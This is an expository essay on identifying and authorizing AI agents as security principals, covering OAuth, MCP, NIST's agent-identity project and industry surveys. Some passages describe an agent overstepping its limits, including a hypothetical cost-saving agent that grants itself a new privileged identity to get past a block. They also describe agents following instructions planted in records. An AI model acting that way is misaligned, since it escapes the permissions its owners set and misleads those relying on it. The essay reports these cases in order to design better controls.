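# AI agents as security principals: identity, authentication and trust

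## Principals, credentials and permissions, and how an AI agent works

In computer security, a principal is an entity that an access-control system can name, grant permissions to and hold accountable for requests. An employee with a login is a principal, and so is a backup program that runs every night under its own account. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop so that the model can choose and carry out actions toward a goal, such as searching files, querying a database or sending mail. Each action reaches another system as a request, and the people who run that system need to know whose request it was. They could attribute it to the person who started the agent, the program around the model or the agent itself, and much of the vocabulary for making that choice is about fifty years old.

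### Principals and what they may do

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". They needed the term because people access stored files only through running programs. When someone logs in, the system labels the programs that work for them with a principal's identifier and holds that principal accountable for what those programs do.

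A principal is a name to which permissions and blame attach. Usually each person has one principal, but someone who looks after very valuable data might do unrelated work under a second principal that has no access to that data, so that a mistake cannot damage it. A committee might also own a principal that works only when all its members agree to use it.

Four different jobs depend on that name. Suppose Alice, who works for a company, wants to open a file of customer records.

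- **Identification:** she types the user name "alice", which claims a principal.
- **Authentication:** the system tests the claim, for instance by asking for her password.
- **Authorization:** the file server looks up what "alice" may do with this file, and finds that she may read it but not delete it.
- **Audit:** the server writes down that "alice" opened the file at 10:02, and an investigator can consult the entry months later.

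Identification, authentication, authorization and logging are separate jobs, and doing one well does not make up for doing another badly. A user whose identity is certain may still have no permissions, and a log entry reading "alice" does not show which program acted if three programs share her password. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ask separate questions about these jobs for agents, including what information an agent's identity should include, what counts as strong authentication for it, and how its logs can tie an action back to a human's authorization.

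Authorization can work in two ways, which Saltzer and Schroeder explained with a guard at a door. The guard may check each visitor against a list of names, or the visitor may bring an unforgeable ticket, in which case the guard checks only the ticket. Tickets are faster to check, but the guard does not know how the visitor got one, so accountability becomes "difficult to pinpoint". Most real systems combine the two methods. A guard with a list hands out temporary tickets, which guards further inside accept.

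The same paper contains eight design principles that security engineers still cite, two of which matter most for agents. *Least privilege* means that every program and every user should hold only the permissions that the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer possible causes to investigate afterward. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also makes reusing the result of an earlier check suspect, because the system may keep allowing access after someone has withdrawn the permission.

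Of the remaining principles, fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless a rule allows it, because people soon notice a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful permission can go unnoticed for years. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different parties, to open one lock. Psychological acceptability means making protection easy enough that people apply it correctly without thinking. The other three ask designers to keep the mechanism small, make its design public, and share as little of it as possible between users. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They were also wary of relying on records instead of prevention, since a clever attacker can erase the traces of a break-in. The same concern applies to any audit log that the audited principal can edit.

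### Accounts, keys and tokens

A *user account* is the ordinary principal for a person. A *service account* is a principal for a program that runs with nobody at the keyboard, such as the nightly backup. Either kind of account needs a *credential*: a secret, key, token or certificate that its holder presents to prove an identity or a permission. Passwords do this for people. Programs have often used an *API key*, a long random string that a service issues to a developer and that the developer's program attaches to every request. API keys are convenient and leak easily. Anyone who copies one out of a configuration file can use it, and many stay valid until somebody remembers to cancel them. (*Workload identity*, a newer alternative, gives a running piece of software an identity after checks on where and how it runs.)

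None of this covers a program that needs to reach a person's data at another company. People used to give such programs their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (ed. Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this: the program has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, the owner cannot cut off one program without cutting off all of them, and a break-in at any one program exposes everything the password protects. The OAuth standard instead gives the program its own, more limited credential.

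Hardt's example is a woman who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She is the *resource owner*, or simply the user. The printing service is the *client*. The photo site is the *resource server*, and it trusts an *authorization server* to handle logins and approvals. In the usual form of the exchange:

1. The printing service sends her browser to the authorization server with a request for access.
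2. She logs in there and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the printing service with a temporary code.
3. The printing service returns the code to the authorization server, which checks it and issues an *access token*.
4. The printing service attaches the token to its request, and the photo site checks the token and releases the photos.

The printing service never sees her password. Its token has an expiry date and a *scope*, a list of short labels that limit its use, for example to reading data but not changing it. Under OAuth, each authorization server defines its own labels, so the server's designers decide how narrowly a scope can limit access. A program can also obtain a token for itself, without a user's involvement, by prior arrangement with the authorization server.

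A successor, OAuth 2.1, was still a draft in September 2026. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) point out in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* that the authorization server evaluates its policies only when it creates a token. If the token itself records the access, the resource server afterwards only has to validate the token. This repeats the 1975 arrangement, in which a system checks a list first and then relies on temporary tickets. Under complete mediation, a remembered decision like this is suspect, but a short token lifetime limits how stale it can get.

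Most OAuth tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever presents them. The alternative is *proof of possession*, which checks that the presenter also controls a private key bound to the token. OAuth is a protocol for authorization, not authentication, so an access token represents permission granted to a client. Hardt and colleagues warn that using the token as evidence of who the user is, as some developers do, is not part of the standard. A companion protocol, OpenID Connect, is designed to identify users.

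### One pass around the loop

In the printing example, programmers decided in advance which requests the client would make, but nobody does this for an agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, uses this difference to define an agent as an AI system that takes actions based on decisions made at inference time, that is, while the model is producing its output.

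*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as it handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The *harness* is ordinary software around the model that passes it inputs, executes its tool calls and usually holds its credentials. The harness first assembles the model's *context*, a long text containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and finally the user's request.

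The model reads the context and produces either a final reply or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a function, query data or act on another system. Here it proposes a shell command that prints the README file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the context, and sends the enlarged context back to the model, which can now use the file's contents to propose the next step. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply. According to Bolin, this could take hundreds of tool calls.

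This division of labor helps security. Because the model only produces text and the harness turns that text into action, the harness can keep passwords and tokens from the model and check each call before executing it. But these safeguards may not apply equally to every tool. Codex, for example, sandboxes its own shell tool but not tools from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

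A restriction is weaker in the context than in the scope of a token, where it does not depend on the model. The context mixes the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of any file the agent opens. Codex labels messages by role to indicate how much weight the model should give each one, but the labels don't guarantee that the model will comply. When the context grows too long, the harness also replaces it with a condensed version. A restriction stated only in the conversation therefore lasts only as long as the model follows it and the condensed version keeps it.

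### Tools from elsewhere, and agents that start agents

Agents increasingly use the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open protocol, to discover and call external tools and data sources. Developers previously had to write a custom connection for every new data source, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The MCP documentation compares the protocol to a USB-C port, which connects many devices through one type of socket. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, but they leave little doubt that developers have adopted the protocol.

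An MCP *server* is a program that offers tools, for example a search over a company's database. The *host* is the application that contains the agent, and it opens a separate *client* connection to each server. The client asks the server for a list of its tools, which gives each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The harness passes the list to the model. In an example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client then calls a tool named "get_weather" with the location "New York", and the server returns the temperature as text. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call.

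Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host keeps the full conversation and servers receive only the information they need. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that a server handles each request without the context that led to it. The server is what security engineers call a *relying party*, a system that receives a request and must decide whether to accept the identity and authority behind it. An MCP server typically receives a tool's name, some arguments and perhaps a token, which don't show whether the user asked for the call or a sentence in some document prompted it.

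In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) write that MCP authorization assumes a person will approve access in a browser, but callers are increasingly cloud agents acting for someone who is not present. The two lead maintainers have made agent identity one of their priorities for coming versions. They have also moved the protocol to two releases a year, so these versions should arrive on a steadier schedule (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

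Some of those callers will be *sub-agents*, which are agents that another agent starts, or hands work to, for part of a task. A sub-agent runs its own loop with its own context. The first agent sends it text and gets a result back, much as with any other tool call. Before returning that result, the sub-agent may send requests to other systems, using either its own credentials or those the first agent passed along.

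### Alice's report

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an office task that involves all of these concepts. In a version adapted from the paper, Alice asks her assistant, an AI agent, to prepare a report from a set of records her company has approved for the purpose. A second agent is to review the draft before the assistant sends the finished report to one recipient outside the company.

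Four of Zhou and Zhang's terms help describe what Alice may do and what she lets the assistant do. Her *authority* is everything she may access and every effect she may produce, which might include opening thousands of records and writing to anyone. A *permission* covers one specific operation, such as reading a single record. A *grant* delegates part of her authority to the assistant under conditions that specify the records, the reviewer and the recipient. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation of a sensitive step, such as clicking "send" after reading the report. None of these limits is built into the tools, so the assistant's mail tool will accept any address.

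The work crosses several boundaries, and permission to cross one does not extend to the next. The assistant needs access to the records. When it passes the draft to the reviewing agent, it discloses the records' contents to another principal. If it has an outside service process the figures, it discloses them to that service too, a step Alice never mentioned and may not expect. Sending the report permanently releases information outside the company. Alice might also withdraw her approval while the message waits in a queue, or the reviewing agent might keep working from a plan the assistant has dropped. If no acknowledgement arrives after sending, the assistant cannot tell whether a second attempt would repair a failure or deliver the report twice.

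Suppose the system that holds the records receives a request to read one. If the assistant is using Alice's own token, the system will log "alice", as it would if she had opened the record herself. If the company runs all its agents under one service account, the system will log that account, but not Alice or the particular agent. If the assistant has passed its bearer token to the reviewing agent, the system cannot distinguish between the two.

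Better credentials could resolve all of that, but they would not show whether the company's mail server should rely on a message. Even if the server can establish beyond doubt that the message comes from Alice's assistant, acting under a grant from Alice, the assistant may have misunderstood her or followed an instruction that someone planted in one of the records. The message would still carry the same valid credentials. Every system that handles a piece of Alice's report therefore has to determine both who is making the request and whether that party can be relied on.

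## The argument that an AI agent is a principal in its own right

If Alice's assistant had its own name, the mail server's log could show that the assistant sent the report on her behalf. Several researchers now want agents to have such names. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, ask that agents be "first-class actors" that don't impersonate users or ordinary services. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an agentic system as an "active, identity-bearing enterprise actor" that needs at least as much governance as a human user with special privileges.

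The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar view in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo. The post calls for treating agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and *entitlements* (the permissions that belong to an identity). It also calls for tying each agent's identity to that of the user or system operating it.

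### Three meanings of "principal"

In agency law, a principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts, and whom the agent's authorized acts can bind. In economics, a principal relies on an agent who has different interests and better information, and has to find a way to get good work from the agent anyway. Alice is the principal in both senses. To a lawyer, "the agent is a principal" sounds like a contradiction, or a claim that the assistant works for itself.

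In computer security, Alice and the assistant can both be principals. Calling the assistant a principal does not imply that it has interests, legal standing or anyone working for it.

Some papers use "principal" in both senses. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) counts the organizations that treat agents as "independent identity principals", which is the security sense, but also discusses whether an agent is carrying out "its registered principal's intent", which is the legal or economic sense. The argument that agents should be principals needs only the security sense.

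### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Access control should attribute a request to whatever selected it.
2. The code of a conventional program largely fixes the range of things it will do, while an agent selects its operations as it runs.
3. Neither the user's identity nor a shared service account records that selection.

The conclusion is that the agent needs its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, tied to an accountable person or organization.

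Strictly, the premises show only that the assistant needs its own identifier. The assistant could log in as Alice and label each request "sent by the assistant", but any program can label its requests that way, so a relying party needs a credential to check the claim. The case for separate entitlements rests on least privilege. Alice may write to anyone, while the assistant needs to write to only one recipient. While the two share an identity, the company cannot easily give the assistant fewer permissions than Alice has, and it cannot shut the assistant out without shutting Alice out too.

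The first premise departs from older practice. Saltzer and Schroeder's systems attributed a program's actions to the person who ran it, which made sense when that person had chosen the program for a known job. The word "selected" is also ambiguous. Alice selected the goal, but the model selected the tool call, perhaps because of a sentence someone else had planted in a record. An access-control system can at best establish which agent sent the request and whose authority the agent was using, and it should record both. Ibrahim and Li likewise want every action checked against the agent's own identity and the delegated authority it holds at that moment.

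### Conventional programs are unpredictable too

One could object that the second premise overstates how fully the behavior of ordinary software is specified in advance. A web browser runs code from whatever site its user visits, and a server with a security flaw may run an attacker's commands.

The browser is a poor example for the objector, though, because engineers responded to this kind of unpredictability in browsers by creating more principals. Nobody can predict what a site's code will do, so browsers keep code from different sites apart and in effect treat each site as a separate principal.

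The premise is also false of many products that companies sell as agents. *AI Agents* (Dern, 2025), written for the identity-security vendor Oasis Security, borrows Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents. In a *workflow*, the model and its tools follow a path set in code, whereas in an *agent* the model directs its own process and picks its own tools. A workflow that calls a model once to summarize a document makes requests about as predictable as any other program's, and so does a true agent whose only tool reads the weather. The premise applies most strongly to agents with general tools, such as a shell that runs any command.

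Dern gives a hypothetical example of such an agent. A company sets up an agent to find savings in its cloud bill, and developers later let it shut down idle machines. By mistake, they also give it permission to change access rights. When the agent reaches a machine it isn't allowed to shut down, it creates a new identity with the necessary rights, uses it to finish the task, and leaves it in place. An ordinary cost-saving script with the same mistaken permission would have stopped with an error message, because nobody had programmed it to create identities.

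That difference matters more than the randomness Otsuka and colleagues emphasize, where one model can give different outputs for the same input. Even a perfectly repeatable agent would take steps nobody had written down, in response to text nobody had seen when the agent was built. An unnecessary permission in a conventional program is mostly dangerous if the program has a bug or an attacker takes it over, but an agent could use that permission during normal work. NIST warns that agents may use unexpected tools or data, and may even find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access.

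Ibrahim and Li add that an agent can discover new tools and other agents while it runs, so its designers cannot define the system's boundaries in advance. In early 2026, NIST had not settled how much of this is specific to AI agents. Booth and colleagues asked the public how AI agents differ from other software agents and from *microservices*, the small programs that make up many modern applications and call one another over a network. They also asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are hard to predict. The second premise is best read as a claim about degree, and the degree is large for an agent with shell access.

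### An agent as just another workload

Another objection is that agents are unpredictable but don't need a new category. The main draft on agent authentication at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, treats an agent as a workload. Companies already give workloads identities, and Booth and colleagues themselves write of "agent workloads" when they discuss existing tools for doing this.

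Vendors tend to resist the view that agents are ordinary workloads. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, says in a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, that agents "are not just another workload" and are "a new type of identity", because each agent's access has to be continuously limited to its purpose. That is a reason to manage an agent's permissions differently, but it could be right even if agents get their identities exactly as other workloads do.

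The workload view also supports most of the argument, because a workload with its own identity is already a principal. Anyone who says that agents are workloads agrees that they should have their own identifiers and credentials. The remaining dispute is over whether a workload identity contains enough information. Otsuka and colleagues point out that it authenticates the container but not its content, and that thousands of workloads may run the same agent at once. It also may not show whom the agent is working for. This was seldom a problem with the nightly backup, which always worked for the whole company, but Alice's assistant may work for Alice in the morning and for a colleague in the afternoon. An agent therefore looks like a workload that also needs a record of delegation.

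Comparing agents to employees is less useful. In a January 2025 speech, Jensen Huang of Nvidia predicted that companies would bring agents in "just like you onboard an employee". Dern replies that agents often have no designated owner and no process for removing their access when the work ends, and that a single misconfigured agent could create dozens of privileged identities in a day.

### Old failures at greater speed

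*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) illustrates the third premise with a hypothetical case. A team builds an agent that reads purchase requests and places orders. To meet a tight deadline, the team runs it under an existing service account with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has awarded contracts without competition, renewed others at outdated prices, and changed suppliers' bank details. The evidence is scattered across chat records, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which gives a complete account.

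According to NIST, running an agent under its user's own account also undermines *non-repudiation*, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot credibly deny it. If the agent logs in as Alice, she can deny a payment she made, and she may have trouble disowning one she didn't make.

But none of this is unique to AI. Security staff have long told people not to share passwords, and Bradshaw's team could have avoided part of its trouble by creating a new service account. Fisher and Galluzzo concede that most of the problems in their post have troubled identity management for decades. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, left a November IETF meeting with much the same impression. The standards community has worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades, and AI now exposes the unsolved parts of that work at greater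 speed and scale.

This objection does not refute the third premise, which does not require the failure to be new. If shared accounts hid what ordinary programs did, they also hide what agents do, and agents do more. The objection does weaken the case for designing new identity systems from scratch. Otsuka and colleagues make that case, concluding that identity systems for agents "must be designed from first principles" because systems designed for humans cannot be adapted to them. NIST, by contrast, views established standards as the foundation to build on.

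The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Otsuka and colleagues mainly criticize systems that assume a person is using a browser. They rate existing workload identity standards as ready for production and find the serious gaps in delegation, especially where one agent hands work to another, which then hands it on again. Their assessment therefore supports reusing existing standards for authentication and doing new work on delegation.

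### Permissions that need no name

Some computer scientists would attach permissions to *capabilities* instead of identities. A capability is a version of Saltzer and Schroeder's ticket that designates a resource and authorizes its holder to use it. Alice could give the assistant one capability for each approved record and another for sending one message to one address.

Giving an assistant only the capabilities for its current task leaves much less for anyone to misuse. A program that holds standing permissions under its own name can become a *confused deputy*, meaning that someone without those permissions gets it to use them on their behalf.

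Flanagan argues that a service can establish that an agent has the authority to do something without learning who granted it. What a service needs to know depends on its purpose, and sometimes it may not need to identify the agent at all. Identifying agents can also reduce privacy, because an observer who can link one person's agents across services may learn what the person was trying to do and under what constraints. Flanagan's example is a traveler who needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer.

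If the assistant passes a pure capability to the reviewing agent and a record leaks, the log does not show which agent used the capability, just as it would not show who used a ticket. Alice's company can solve this by issuing a separate capability to each agent, binding it to a key that only that agent controls, and recording which agent received which capability. That record lists agents by name or number, so the company still needs identifiers for accountability, even though the relying party never sees them.

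*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a legal version of this idea. AI agents would act through a proposed legal entity, the "A-corp", which signs every action with a cryptographic key. A bank that receives a transfer order could check the signature without deciding whether the same AI was running yesterday. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the order back through a chain of delegation to the A-corp and the human behind it.

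The capability objection therefore weakens the case for attaching permanent entitlements to the agent's identifier, but not the case for the identifier itself. The three premises do not require the assistant to keep its access to the records after it finishes the report.

### Who answers for a named agent

One objection to treating agents as principals is that it makes it easier for people to avoid responsibility, because others may blame the agent named in the log. If a log entry reads "agent 7 renewed the contract", a manager may take that as the explanation and stop looking for the person who gave the agent its task and permissions. Nobody can sue or fire the agent, and Otsuka and colleagues stress that it has no legal standing apart from the person or organization behind it.

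The danger is real if the company issues an identifier without linking it to an accountable person or organization, which is why the conclusion also requires that link. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the best reason to identify agents. If an agent overspends its budget or buys something its user had ruled out, someone has to work out which parties were involved and what each had authorized. The identifier makes that inquiry possible, although who must then pay is a legal question. Leaving the agent unnamed in Bradshaw's example did not make it any clearer who was responsible.

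Each agent may have to be deliberately linked to a party that is accountable for it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a national system of agent identity in China, observes that it is harder to say who is responsible for agents than for traditional software, because agents are easy to create and cross organizational boundaries. The proposed system therefore adds a step that links each agent to an accountable party. The paper also notes that a small business has good reason not to reveal its legal identity to every platform its agent uses. A relying party may only need to know that an accountable party exists and that investigators could find it.

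Ibrahim and Li would let an agent function only under a user's delegation. That is too strict for agents such as Bradshaw's purchasing assistant, which runs unattended and has no particular user. Bradshaw proposes a named sponsor for every agent, whether or not a person takes part in each task. NIST also accommodates such agents by letting an agent's identity refer to either a user or the system that operates the agent.

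### NIST's project

Booth and colleagues wrote their February 2026 concept paper to test interest in a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercially available products. The public could comment until April 2. The proposed project covers agents inside companies, such as assistants for office staff, security agents and programming agents. It leaves out agents from untrusted sources outside a company, at least at first. The project would end in a practice guide.

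*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on November 10, 2026, reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The announcement still calls the project "planned". The August post, which draws on the comments, is the clearest statement so far of what NIST wants. It warns against shared and local accounts, long-lived keys, overly broad access, and asking people to approve so many actions that they stop reading the requests. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October.

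The call for "first-class entities" is advice on a government blog, and no company has to follow it. Fisher and Galluzzo admit that it is hard to apply to consumers. A shop has little or no control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer, particularly if the customer has given the agent a password. Fisher and Galluzzo expect this to continue until the secure method is also the easy one. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, federal agencies do not yet have a unified system for establishing the identity of their own agents.

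### How organizations identify their agents now

Otsuka and colleagues state that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent principals, and that the rest use shared API keys (45.6%) or credentials inherited from people. They cite *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the interfaces they call. Shadow AI Watch, a website that summarized the report, describes two separate samples, one of 919 participants in leadership and technical roles and one of 750 technology executives. IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) reports that the research firm Opinion Matters polled the executives, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain.

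Shadow AI Watch gives the 21.9% as a share of "teams", which suggests that it comes from the sample of 919. It also defines the 45.6% more narrowly, as the share of teams that rely on shared API keys for authentication between agents. If so, the two figures measure different things, and Otsuka and colleagues are wrong to present the 45.6% as part of the remaining 78.1%.

Other surveys suggest that more organizations treat agents as principals. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 52% of organizations said they use workload identities for agents, 43% shared service accounts, and 31% the identities of human users. These shares add up to more than 100%, so many organizations evidently use more than one. An agent with its own workload identity is a principal, whatever its owners call it. By that measure,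 about half of the organizations, rather than a fifth, already treat at least some of their agents as principals.

The Alliance has run similar surveys for other sponsors, including one with Strata Identity (2026) on tracing what agents do and one with Zenity on who owns them.

| Survey | Sponsor | Responses | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, as summarized by Shadow AI Watch | Gravitee | 919 (probably) | 21.9% of teams treat agents as independent, identity-bearing entities |
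| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | Aembit | 228 | 68% cannot clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity |
| Cloud Security Alliance, September–October 2025 | Strata Identity | 285 | 28% can reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system in all environments |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | 445 | 15% say that at least 76% of their agents have a defined owner |

All four sponsors sell products for securing or managing agents, and Aembit and Strata helped write the questionnaires for their surveys. The agreement between the surveys is therefore weak evidence, and the exact percentages deserve little trust. Some answers are still informative. In the Aembit survey, 57% of respondents reported moderate or high confidence in how they limit agents' identities, yet a third did not know how often their agents' credentials are replaced. The most common way to contain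 a misbehaving agent, which 49% reported, was to disable its identity or cancel its tokens. Where agents share a service account or use an employee's identity, disabling that identity also cuts off the other programs or the employee.

These figures also go out of date quickly. Gravitee earlier estimated that large American and British companies had about 3 million agents. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that its estimate had risen to 7.2 million by June 2026. If both estimates are roughly right, most of the agents running in June did not exist when Gravitee asked companies how they identify their agents.

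## What an agent's identity refers to

Gravitee's estimate of 7.2 million agents depends on what counts as one agent. A company that gives the same programming assistant to a thousand engineers might have one agent or a thousand. The count matters for access control too, because permissions, log entries and cancellations attach to whatever an identifier names. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things it could name:

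| What the identifier names | What stays constant | What changes it | Record that describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The weights (the numbers learned in training) and the architecture | Retraining | Model card, hash of the weights |
| Configured agent | The system prompt, persona, tools and memory | Edits to any of these | Agent card, hash of the system prompt |
| Running instance | One process or container on one machine | Stopping or replacing the process | Short-lived workload certificate or token |
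| Delegated role | Who granted the authority and what it covers | Expiry, withdrawal or a new grant | OAuth token recording the grant |

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes when the file changes. A *model card* is a developer's description of a model's training data, intended use and test results. The card does not prove that the model answering requests is the one it describes.

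Alice's assistant has an identity of each kind. Thousands of unrelated agents may use the same model, so the model's name does not distinguish the assistant from them. The assistant's configuration does, at least until someone edits it. Otsuka and colleagues do not list memory as part of the configuration, but it fits best there because their definition includes "runtime state". They say a configured agent lasts for a session or task, which is too short for some products. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, describes hosted agents that each serve one chat channel or code repository and may last for weeks or months.

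A delegated role differs from the other three, as Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge, because a model, an agent or an instance can each hold one. When the assistant switches from working for Alice to working for a colleague, its role changes but its configuration stays the same.

### When is it the same agent?

Some changes clearly should not affect an agent's identity. Carleton's draft forbids platforms from changing an agent's identifier when someone renames the agent. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), another IETF proposal, applies the same rule when an agent replaces its cryptographic key. Other changes make an agent count as different for some purposes but not others.

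Suppose a thousand instances run from one configuration. For someone reviewing the system prompt or choosing the tools, they are one agent, because any edit affects them all. Someone investigating an incident needs to tell them apart. *Client instances are actors not new clients*, a blog post by McGuinness, gives a hypothetical example in which a company uses a vendor's "planner-agent". At 14:32, one instance sends 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The user had approved the access, the token is valid, and the company's log correctly names the user and planner-agent. But the vendor runs thousands of instances, and the log does not show which one acted. The company cannot tell whether stopping that instance would be enough or whether the vendor has to shut down planner-agent for every customer.

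A rating or voting system, by contrast, should count the thousand instances as one. Otherwise, Otsuka and colleagues warn, an operator can inflate the count by running more copies.

Next, suppose a provider replaces the model but keeps the product name. Alice would probably say she has the same assistant, and an auditor should be able to connect what it did before and after the change. But for anyone relying on safety tests, it is a different agent, because the tests were run on the old model.

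Engineers have proposed two ways to handle a change to an agent's model. One design that Otsuka and colleagues describe puts a hash of the model's parameters in the agent's identity record, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. McGuinness's profile instead keeps the same identifier and treats the model as a separate fact about the agent. When the main model changes, whoever vouches for the agent must issue fresh evidence before the agent can obtain more tokens under the profile.

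McGuinness's approach seems better for most companies because the agent's history stays under one identifier when the model changes, but it gives relying parties weaker assurance about the model. Under the draft, naming the model is optional, and an agent can send individual operations to other models without updating the record. A renewed token can also repeat the old model's name if the agent renews it without presenting new evidence. If the provider changes the model without telling anyone, the party vouching for the agent may not know.

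Otsuka and colleagues are inconsistent about whether an agent's credential proves which model is running. They write in one place that it does, but in another that current mechanisms do not authenticate the model's weights at all. Ordinary workload credentials do not authenticate the weights, so the first claim could only be true of designs that tie the credential to the model.

Copying an agent's memory is harder to classify. Suppose someone copies the assistant's memory into a second agent with the same model and similar instructions. The second agent has Alice's preferences and whatever the first one remembered from her records, so it may seem to Alice like the assistant she already knows. For access control, however, it is a new principal, because it runs as a different instance and Alice has not granted it any permissions. The permissions she gave the first agent should not transfer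 with the memory, but in practice they will if the memory contains a password or a bearer token.

It hardly matters for confidentiality whether the two agents are the same. The second one will still have the information after the company cancels the first one's access to the records. If the company has promised to delete those records, it has to find both copies. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the original memory, the second agent now has that instruction too, so the company has to find both copies of it as well.

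When an agent creates a sub-agent, the two may share a model and some tools, but they should count as separate agents for permissions, for the same reasons that a user and her assistant should. An investigator also needs to know that the two agents are related. Under McGuinness's draft, a sub-agent that needs its own access token gets its own identifier, and the token also lists the agent that started the sub-agent. A compromised agent cannot hide by starting sub-agents, because all their tokens list it.

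In the planner-agent example, such a token would identify the search sub-agent that took the records and the planner instance that started it at 14:25. The company could then have that sub-agent's credentials revoked and leave the other agents running. This would not have prevented the theft, and any token the sub-agent already held might keep working until it expired.

A sub-agent that only summarizes text for its parent and never contacts another system may not need an identifier that outsiders can see.

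Finally, suppose that one of Alice's records contains a planted instruction and the assistant follows it. Its weights, stored system prompt, process and token do not change. Otsuka and colleagues call this "puppeteering" and note that every cryptographic check still succeeds. For accountability and containment, it is still the same agent, so the log should name it and security staff should be able to use that name to shut it down. But anyone who accepted the message because they trusted the assistant has been misled, because the identifier did not reflect the change in its behavior.

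A finer definition of identity would not solve the problem of injected text. If every new text in the context created a new identity, the assistant would become a new principal each time it opened a file, and nobody could grant it permissions in advance. Detecting injected text or limiting its effects is a separate task from identifying the agent.

### Software or an instance of it

In OAuth, a client identifier tells the authorization server which client is asking for access. For the photo-printing service, it didn't matter whether the identifier referred to the software or to one running copy. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests that a client identifier could serve as a local identifier for an AI agent, meaningful only within the domain of the server that recognizes it. But an agent platform typically registers one client identifier for all its agents, so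 the identifier doesn't distinguish one agent from another.

This ambiguity is older than AI agents. According to McGuinness's post, Microsoft uses a small set of client registrations for its Office applications across millions of devices, and relies on its own device records to tell the copies apart. That works inside one company's systems, but an outside service that receives only the token cannot use those records.

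By mid-2026 the IETF's OAuth working group had more proposals about agents than it could read. *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (IETF, 2026) records that George Fletcher, a participant, had found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months. One participant complained that people were using different words for the same thing, including "AI Agent" and "Instance". *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes further meetings in September and October, which examined whether some of OAuth's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement.

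In November the group held a joint session in San Francisco with the IETF's working group on workload identity. The participants discussed what a client identifier should refer to, but Flanagan does not report a decision. Flanagan admits that the community has "not always been terribly precise" about the difference between a piece of software and an instance of it.

One option is for the client identifier to name only the software. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a draft that the OAuth group has adopted, makes the identifier a web address. The authorization server fetches a published description of the client from that address, so the client doesn't need to register beforehand. The Model Context Protocol had earlier relied on letting any client register itself, which South criticizes for creating large numbers of anonymous clients. A web address connects the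 software to whoever controls the site, but all running copies of the software can share the same address.

Another option is to register every instance as a separate client. McGuinness calculates that 1,000 agents each starting five sub-agents a day would require about 1.8 million registrations a year. Separate registrations would also hide that the instances belong to one application, which is what the user or administrator approved. McGuinness therefore proposes keeping the client identifier for the software and adding a separate identifier for the instance. This is the most convincing answer, because approving an application and investigating an incident require different information.

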